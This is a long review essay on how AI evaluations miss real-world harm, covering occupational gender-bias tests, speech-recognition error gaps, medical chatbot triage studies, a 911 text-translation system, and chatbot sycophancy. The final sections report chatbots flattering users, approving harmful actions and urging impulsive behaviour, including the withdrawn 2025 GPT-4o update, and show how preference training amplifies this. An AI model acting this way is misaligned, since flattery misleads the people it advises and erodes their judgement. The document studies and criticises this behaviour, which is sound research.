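In the standard test, the model receives an occupation and the word "is", such as "accountant is". Researchers look up how likely the model is to continue with a word from a male list ("he", "his", "boy") or a female one. Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations, half of them mostly held by women. They calculated three bias measures, each an average over the occupations, where m and f are the probabilities of male and female words, and s and a are the probabilities of words that fit or contradict the stereotype:

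- Neutrality = average of |m − f|
- Skew = average of (m − f)
- Stereotype = average of (s − a)

The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a model gives female words a probability of 0.9 for "nurse" and male words a probability of 0.9 for "mechanic". Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, which is bad, but its skew is 0 because the opposite gender preferences for the two occupations cancel out.

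For the realistic versions, the researchers asked models for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. They generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation, used the pronouns to classify each text as male or female, and calculated the same three measures.

The standard test could be run on seven of the nine models. The rank correlations between its results and the realistic ones varied from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12. Someone who used the standard test to choose the least biased of the seven would have picked the wrong model in all nine comparisons (three measures for each of three kinds of text).

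With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It is better evidence that the standard test is unproven than that it is worthless. The seven models, all versions of Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM, are also long out of date.

Scores on the realistic tests barely correlated with one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Replacing the standard test with a single better one may therefore not be enough. A publisher of children's stories may have to test models on children's stories, and a language school on its own exercises.

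Lum and colleagues call their approach "RUTEd", for realistic use and tangible effects, but they tested only realistic use. They did not study whether a child who hears the stories comes to think that only men can be mechanics, and they say that research on tangible effects is still needed. They therefore compared two properties of a model's output, whereas Savoldi and colleagues compared a property of the output with the work it caused.

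### What speech recognition errors do to people

In speech recognition, researchers measured the gap between groups first and studied its effects on people afterwards. The usual measure is the word error rate. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, give the formula:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the system replaces with another word, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number of words the person said. If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the system transcribes it as "sit a timer for ten minutes", the error rate is one in six, or 17%. The rate is the same if the system transcribes it as "set a timer for two minutes", but that error is much worse for someone who is cooking, because the timer would go off eight minutes early.

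In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers in the US and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared recordings of identical phrases, so the systems had trouble with pronunciation, not just vocabulary or grammar.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 Black users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. All but two said they changed the way they spoke so that the technology would understand them, and 20 said that having to do so bothered them. One reported that a message was sent with the opposite of its intended meaning and wasted a lot of someone else's time. Five blamed errors on their own way of speaking.

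The diaries show kinds of harm that a word error rate can't, but not how common they are. The researchers chose people who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of them adapted their speech. The study also had no white participants, so it can't show how much of the annoyance was the kind everyone sometimes feels with voice assistants.

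Both studies are now old, but newer measurements still show a gap. Scott and colleagues report average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers on four commercial systems, but their 2022 tests used only four speakers per group, reading from word lists. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, tested a research system that combined OpenAI's Whisper with an LLM. They used a much larger set of recordings and found error rates of 27.2% for Black speakers, 20.6% for white speakers and 13.7% for Asian speakers. Since each team used different recordings, the smaller gaps don't prove that the technology has become fairer since 2020.

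Kolluri and colleagues also show how an average can hide harm to one group. Developers often prune a model, removing some of its layers to make it cheaper to run. When the researchers removed two of Whisper's 32 layers, the overall error rate fell from 21.6% to 21.1%, but the rate for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

The most recent study of users is larger than the diary study. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed or interviewed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and along the Gulf Coast between 2023 and 2025. They included Black, Caribbean, Creole and Native American speakers. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves and half stopped using it. All of them said they used voice technology regularly, so many of those who stopped probably meant that they gave up on that occasion. More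 than half felt excluded because of their culture or ethnicity, and one person in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language."

Liang and Wassink had no comparison group either, and they didn't measure how often systems misunderstood these speakers. Their study therefore can't show how much distress a given error rate causes, or how much more distress these speakers experience than others do. The translation experiment compared two groups carefully but included no affected women. None of these studies both measured the errors that real users encountered and compared the consequences between groups.

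A participant from the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" for Siri when they wanted a quick response. If a company calculates its error rate from recordings of everyday use, requests that succeed this way make the system look better at understanding Black speakers than it is. Researchers can avoid this by recording people's natural speech, but they then miss the effort people put into being understood.

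## Medical chatbots that do well alone and badly with real users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave the same medical scenarios to three LLMs and to members of the public who could ask one of those LLMs for help. The LLMs did much better alone than people did with an LLM's help.

*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that 32% of American adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, in a March 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF. Of those who had, 41% said a major reason was wanting information before deciding whether to see a professional, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). Some say the advice harmed them. In July 2026 a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting treatment when he had a pulmonary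 embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A lawsuit can't show how often this happens, but a pulmonary embolism was also one of the cases in the experiment.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home has to decide whether to get medical help. The cases included a common cold, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Each scenario contained irrelevant details about diet, habits and past illnesses, so participants had to work out what mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and Bean and colleagues combined their lists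 into an answer key.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), without knowing which model they had. The control group could use any source they normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 answers per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

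When the models received the full scenarios and the same questions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds compare successes with failures, so the control group's success rate was less than 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, for example, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

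Knowing what to do matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the condition. Someone with a brain haemorrhage can call an ambulance without knowing what it is called. The chatbots made no detectable difference to whether people chose the right course of action, and the models alone were only about 12 points better at this than the people using them. For Llama 3, that gap could be due to chance.

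The gap in naming conditions is much larger. But one matching condition was enough for an answer to count as correct, so the scoring exaggerates the gap if the models gave longer lists. Participants with a chatbot listed 1.33 conditions on average, while the models suggested 2.21 per conversation. Comparing these participants with the control group is fairer, since both groups were people answering the same questions.

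### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned:

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
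| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Performance first dropped during the conversation, when the models were less likely to suggest a relevant condition than when given the full scenario. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose to test the model's suggestions against it.

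The models also made mistakes. Two of them began with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the second participant had written that the headache came on suddenly and was "the worst headache ever". A doctor would have asked the first participant how quickly the pain started.

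The second loss came after the model had made a correct suggestion, because participants often left it out of their answer. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants went on to list, so picking from the suggestions at random would have worked almost as well.

The second loss appears to have been at least as large as the first, but later writers tend to mention only the first. Reiter attributes the poor results to users who communicate in a confused way, and *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes them largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the models' solo answers and the conversations, and by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants'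 answers. The comparison is rough because participants could also name conditions that the model hadn't mentioned. Even with a perfect description of the symptoms, a chatbot can fail if the user doesn't recognise which part of its reply matters.

*CARE-Bench* gives an example from a much newer model. In May 2026, its researchers told ChatGPT-5.5 only "I feel dizzy." The right response was to ask for more information, and the model did, but only at the end of its reply, where someone who is actually dizzy may not see it.

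### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers often test medical models on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores with the participants' results. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. In several cases a model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of participants using it succeeded on the matching scenario. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results.

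An exam question supplies the relevant facts and includes the correct answer among the options. The model doesn't have to get the facts from a worried person who doesn't know which ones matter, or present its answer so that the person acts on it. The exam therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of how much a chatbot helps patients.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. The tinnitus scenario had only six questions, so one more correct answer would raise a model's score by 17 points. Three models are also too few to show whether higher-scoring models generally help people more, which a hospital choosing between chatbots would want to know.

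Simulated patients seem more realistic because they hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models about a given scenario. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, producing 300 conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations, almost the same as the models alone. They named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well below the models' 94.9% but well above the real participants. A developer who relied on the simulation would therefore have seen only part of the real users' difficulty in naming conditions and missed their difficulty in deciding what to do.

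The simulation was also bad at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For GPT-4o, if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about 10 points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but a developer could not have used the simulated results to find the dangerous cases.

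Real people also varied much more than simulated patients. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients made the right choice or all ten made the wrong one. A simulated patient is given the whole scenario and can restate the symptoms clearly every time, while a real person may forget a stiff neck or decide that it isn't worth mentioning.

Researchers still use simulated people for safety tests. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* combines 60 invented people with 30 descriptions of symptoms in Japanese. The invented people differ in anxiety, trust in medicine and understanding of health information, and the researchers sorted the model's output into ten actions, from waiting to calling an ambulance. They found that the model persistently underestimated the urgency of some warning signs, which is a good reason to fix it before anyone uses it. If the model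 had passed, the result would have been weak evidence that it was safe for real anxious people, because nobody checked whether they behave like the invented ones.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The experiment has two obvious weaknesses: the participants were recruited online for £2.25 to act out a scenario, and their choices had no effect on anyone's health. Reiter nevertheless calls the study a good example of impact evaluation. Somebody who is really ill might take more care over the conversation, and could answer a question such as "Does it hurt when you breathe in?" from experience. They might also be frightened or in too much pain to read a long reply, so it is hard to know whether their results would be better or worse.

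The study's other weakness is that its models were already well behind the best ones when it came out in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether this will help users. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current models. Later studies have either tested newer models without real users or involved real patients without recording what they decided.

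*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a health version of ChatGPT on 60 written cases. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the clear emergencies and overestimated that of 64.8% of the cases that needed only care at home.

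Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, replied that the test was too much like an exam. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the model to answer with a letter from A to D, to rely only on the information in the message, and to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models were right 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions and 70.1% of the time with messages written the way a patient might write them.

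In one case, an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the correct letter in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. On the prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues released, however, removing the exam instructions helped some models and hurt others.

In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue convincingly that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in real use. They don't show that real use is safer, or claim to. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia. Researchers also played the patients, writing a longer and a shorter message for each case without holding a conversation. Both teams measured how a model responds to a description of symptoms prepared by someone other than a patient.

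Breda and colleagues at Google did study people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four kept asking for more information, some with a doctor's standard questions and some with questions of their own.

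The researchers scored the chatbots on participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare professional, checking whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four chatbots that asked questions were 28% more accurate on average than the one that didn't. In a sample of 517 cases, the chatbots were also more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, though the doctors couldn't examine the patients or ask them anything.

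This is good evidence that developers can reduce the first loss by having the chatbot interview the user. The second loss may remain, since Bean's participants chose badly from about two suggestions and choosing from five could be harder. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbots' lists but did not measure what people concluded from them or did next.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had the most realistic setting, a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients there chatted with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, in the five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every chat by video call and could stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk. The transcript then went to the clinician handling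 the appointment, who was not always the patient's regular doctor.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they made remarks to patients on three occasions, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six chats. Eight weeks later, Brodeur and colleagues checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Doctors who compared the plans without knowing their source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but considered the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

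These results are much better than those of Bean's participants, but they measure something different. The 90% is the accuracy of AMIE's list of diagnoses. The closest figure in the earlier experiment is the share of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. Even these figures are only loosely comparable, because AMIE could list up to seven diagnoses and the patients were different.

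None of the Boston patients had to decide whether to seek care, since they all had an appointment and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. If AMIE misled them, a doctor could correct the mistake before they left the call. The study also excluded people whose main language wasn't English, who had a mental health complaint, or who had only a phone to chat on. Many people who rely on a chatbot because they can't easily see a doctor would not have qualified.

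The study also had no comparison group of similar patients who hadn't used AMIE, so nobody can tell how much difference it made to patients' visits. Of 44 surveys from doctors who had read the transcript, 33 described it as helpful for preparing, and in interviews some doctors said it helped them build rapport faster. The title of Google's announcement of the study's publication in October, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), goes further than the design supports.

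One study, by Cotte and colleagues, did follow what patients intended to do and what care they received after using an AI symptom checker. According to Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, they found that the checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare. This is encouraging, but a dedicated symptom checker may work quite differently from a general chatbot, which depends on the user asking the right question.

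It is therefore still unknown whether the gap has narrowed. Chatbots can now get more of the relevant facts from people, and their suggestions are often right, but researchers would have to record people's decisions to learn whether those decisions are better.

### Translating text messages to 911

The staff at one 911 centre in Ohio had no test results of any kind for their emergency translation system. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes the system. The centre serves a city of 900,000 people, and residents can text the emergency number in any of 55 languages. Software translates their messages for the dispatcher and the replies for the sender.

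The city already had human interpreters for phone calls and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Staff at the centre still prefer calls, partly because they can hear background noise and distress in a caller's voice. They regard texting as an extra option, mainly for people who are deaf or can't safely speak. But a local news report said residents could text in their own language "instead of relying on language interpreters". A person who believed this might use an untested translation instead of a professional interpreter.

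Downing, a social worker who leads a team helping immigrant and refugee victims of crime, visited the centre in September 2025 with Court, a linguist, and two colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali. They brought phrases from real text messages, with their dialect words, slang and typing errors.

Both colleagues had trouble with the system. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in Devanagari, but most of the area's Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in the Latin alphabet. The Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the characters. Messages in non-Latin scripts worked only for customers of the phone company AT&T.

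This was a demonstration with two languages, and Court and colleagues report no error rates and no cases of the system harming anyone. But in one visit, two native speakers found a problem that a benchmark of properly written Nepali sentences would miss entirely, because the people who need the service write differently. A good score on standard Arabic or Nepali would therefore be little reassurance.

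The software company's representative said the aim was to respond faster to people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether responses were faster. No human translator checked the messages at the time or afterwards. The dispatcher usually can't read the original, and the sender sees neither the translation nor the language the system detected. If the system turns "he has a knife" into something harmless, neither is likely to notice.

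Court and colleagues want the service to tell senders that a machine is translating, so that senders can use simpler wording or a different script. They accept that a long warning could take up time in an emergency and say that researchers should test this.

A translation error immediately affects the sender, because help may come late or go to the wrong place, but it is much less clear who would have to answer for it. The software company advertises that it uses Microsoft's translation service, but Microsoft doesn't give the centre access to the model or its training data. The software company had given the staff no evaluation results, and the city had no policy on buying or checking AI systems, although the state did. The dispatchers have to act on the translations, but they had no way of knowing which languages the system handled badly.

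## When users prefer answers that are bad for them

People who text 911 want an accurate translation, even if they can't tell whether they are getting one. People who ask a chatbot for personal advice may prefer the worse answer because it is more flattering. If so, researchers can't discover what harms users just by asking them to rate the output.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users too much or to flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement with a factual claim, which anyone can check, from "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A response can therefore be sycophantic even if it contradicts the user, as when someone writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you."

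### How clicks become a training signal

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences, in three steps:

1. People choose between two responses to the same prompt, or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of responses people preferred.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring responses more often.

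Users who click are doing an evaluator's job, and their clicks can change the answers that other people get.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this process can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the process.) A standard reward model gives responses A and B scores a and b such that

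P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing response then scores 0.405 higher. In the simplest case, where all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses get the other, training changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × (a − b))

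Here β measures how hard the developers push the chatbot towards high scores. If the chatbot agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5.

The same mathematics implies that sycophancy falls if raters prefer corrections. Shapira and colleagues tested which case is more common, using factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for 30% to 40% of the questions. When they had a chatbot write several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on preferences therefore makes a model more sycophantic for a large minority of questions.

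Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky training signal, since nearly all of them come from the person who wrote the prompt.

### The GPT-4o update

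In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

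Before its release, the model did well in two kinds of test. One was a set of fixed evaluations covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The other was an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it, judging by how their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage compared with those of other users.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy either. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April, then began to withdraw it on 28 April.

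The A/B test measured whether real users liked the model and kept using it, not whether its advice helped them. The testers, who didn't depend on the advice, came closer to noticing the problem.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some models early. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either statement how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people took its bad advice.

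### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues measured both how often chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. They first tested 11 models on three sets of prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. They used only Reddit posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. An LLM judge decided whether each response approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

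The models approved in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. On the general requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models approved "48% more" on average. The article's charts show differences from the human rate, so this probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The headline finding, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, seems to combine this gap with the one on Reddit.

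These rates leave out responses that took no clear side. For the harmful actions, the median model's rate is based on 1,432 responses to 6,560 statements. On these figures, a typical model explicitly approved of about one harmful action in ten, which is worrying but much less than half. Newer models have replaced most of the 11, which included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family.

The experiments on people depend less on which models are current, because the researchers controlled how agreeable the responses were. They registered their plans in advance and recruited 2,405 people in the US. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas where the Reddit forum had judged the person to be wrong. They read a response that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. The first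 experiment also compared a warm, human-like style with a neutral one. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the response.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

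Participants in all three experiments used 1-to-7 scales to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who got sycophantic responses and those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
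|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two styles | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read critical responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Yet participants rated the quality of the sycophantic responses 9% to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

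Neither a warm style nor the supposed author made a significant difference to people's judgement of the conflict, although participants trusted the response more when they thought a person had written it. Many participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. A label warning users that they are reading AI advice would therefore probably not protect them.

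The experiments have a significant weakness, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison group got responses that disapproved of them, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise rather than flattery making them less willing. The team had tried neutral responses, but participants often took them as approval.

The live chat is the most realistic experiment, but its results are harder to interpret as evidence of harm. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right and owed no apology. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace.

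### Was the comparison fair?

*In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary by the social psychologist Anat Perry in the same issue of *Science*, accepts that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements and behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Perry says such AI is appealing because "it makes us feel good".

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University was more critical in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter *Science* published in July. Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect but questioned the human baseline. In a passage that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argued that people are sycophantic too and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how they talk to one another in real life. If so, a friend might well have taken the user's side.

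In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a neutral opinion, and they got similar results with crowdworkers as judges. They leave open whether close friends would differ more or less from the models.

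This is a reasonable defence, and it complicates the argument that evaluators miss harm because they don't bear the consequences. Having no stake in a quarrel can make it easier to judge. The Reddit voters had nothing to lose by telling someone in the wrong so, while that person had a strong reason not to see it.

### Longer studies and a null result

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral group, using a second step to remove any approving language from the neutral chatbot's responses. In their main study, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

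By the end of the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people, rate themselves more favourably than the average person, or become less humble about their own opinions. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated. The researchers also chose topics where approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday use might have less effect.

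In a further experiment, the same team had 1,099 participants discuss a conflict with a chatbot in a single conversation. They found no sign that a sycophantic chatbot made participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results can both be true. But the null result makes it more likely that part of the effect in the *Science* paper came from the critical responses.

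In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They found that repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they thought it was more than tailored responses did. They didn't vary sycophancy, and because everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show how people's views would have changed without one. But it suggests that ratings after a first conversation poorly predict ratings after the fifth.

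### Who may call the answer bad?

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister, asks a chatbot about it, and feels better when it takes his side. He is an adult, and he prefers this answer. A researcher who calls it bad for him seems to be replacing his values with the researcher's own. This is the paternalism objection, and it applies more strongly to a company that changes the answer for his own good.

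Some evidence supports him. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three components and finds that people associate one, excitement, with good qualities in a chatbot. Its results also link sycophancy with empathy, so removing sycophancy from a chatbot may also remove some empathy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' discussions of ChatGPT and finds positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of them. One user wrote that validation from AI had improved a woman's mental health and life. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, but it is hard to dismiss them as simply confused.

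A chatbot that avoids flattering its users can still be overbearing. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers what its users need, warns that AI often phrases its output with an authority that hides the subjective judgements behind it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own values for theirs, however good its intentions.

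One way to reject the objection is to deny that the man's preference is really his own. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that a user who has gradually handed their judgement over to a chatbot may be entirely satisfied, so satisfaction doesn't prove autonomy. That is true, but relying on it is dangerous, because if researchers may disregard whatever a satisfied user says, the user cannot show that the researchers are wrong. The paper offers a partial safeguard, which is to look at how the person decided, including whether they had real alternatives and could disagree.

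The objection also applies less to measuring flattery than to controlling it. Researchers can find out what flattery does and tell users, who can still choose it. At present users are poorly placed to choose, because they are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, according to research summarised in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). A company that leaves everything to users' clicks is still deciding how its chatbot will treat them, because it chose to train on those clicks.

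Researchers still need a standard for "bad" that doesn't simply express their own taste. There are at least three candidates.

**Asking the person again later** leaves the judgement with the user and sometimes gives a different answer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some versions behaved like a friend, with humour and talk of feelings, and others were cold and formal. After the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was four points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers who train on first impressions overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

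However, the result depends on what users are asked. As the friendly versions lost their appeal, their users became more attached to them and more interested in having AI companions in future. A company that asked "Do you want to continue?" would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that asked "Are you enjoying this?" In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot still found it more helpful than the others after three weeks, so asking them again would not have revealed a problem.

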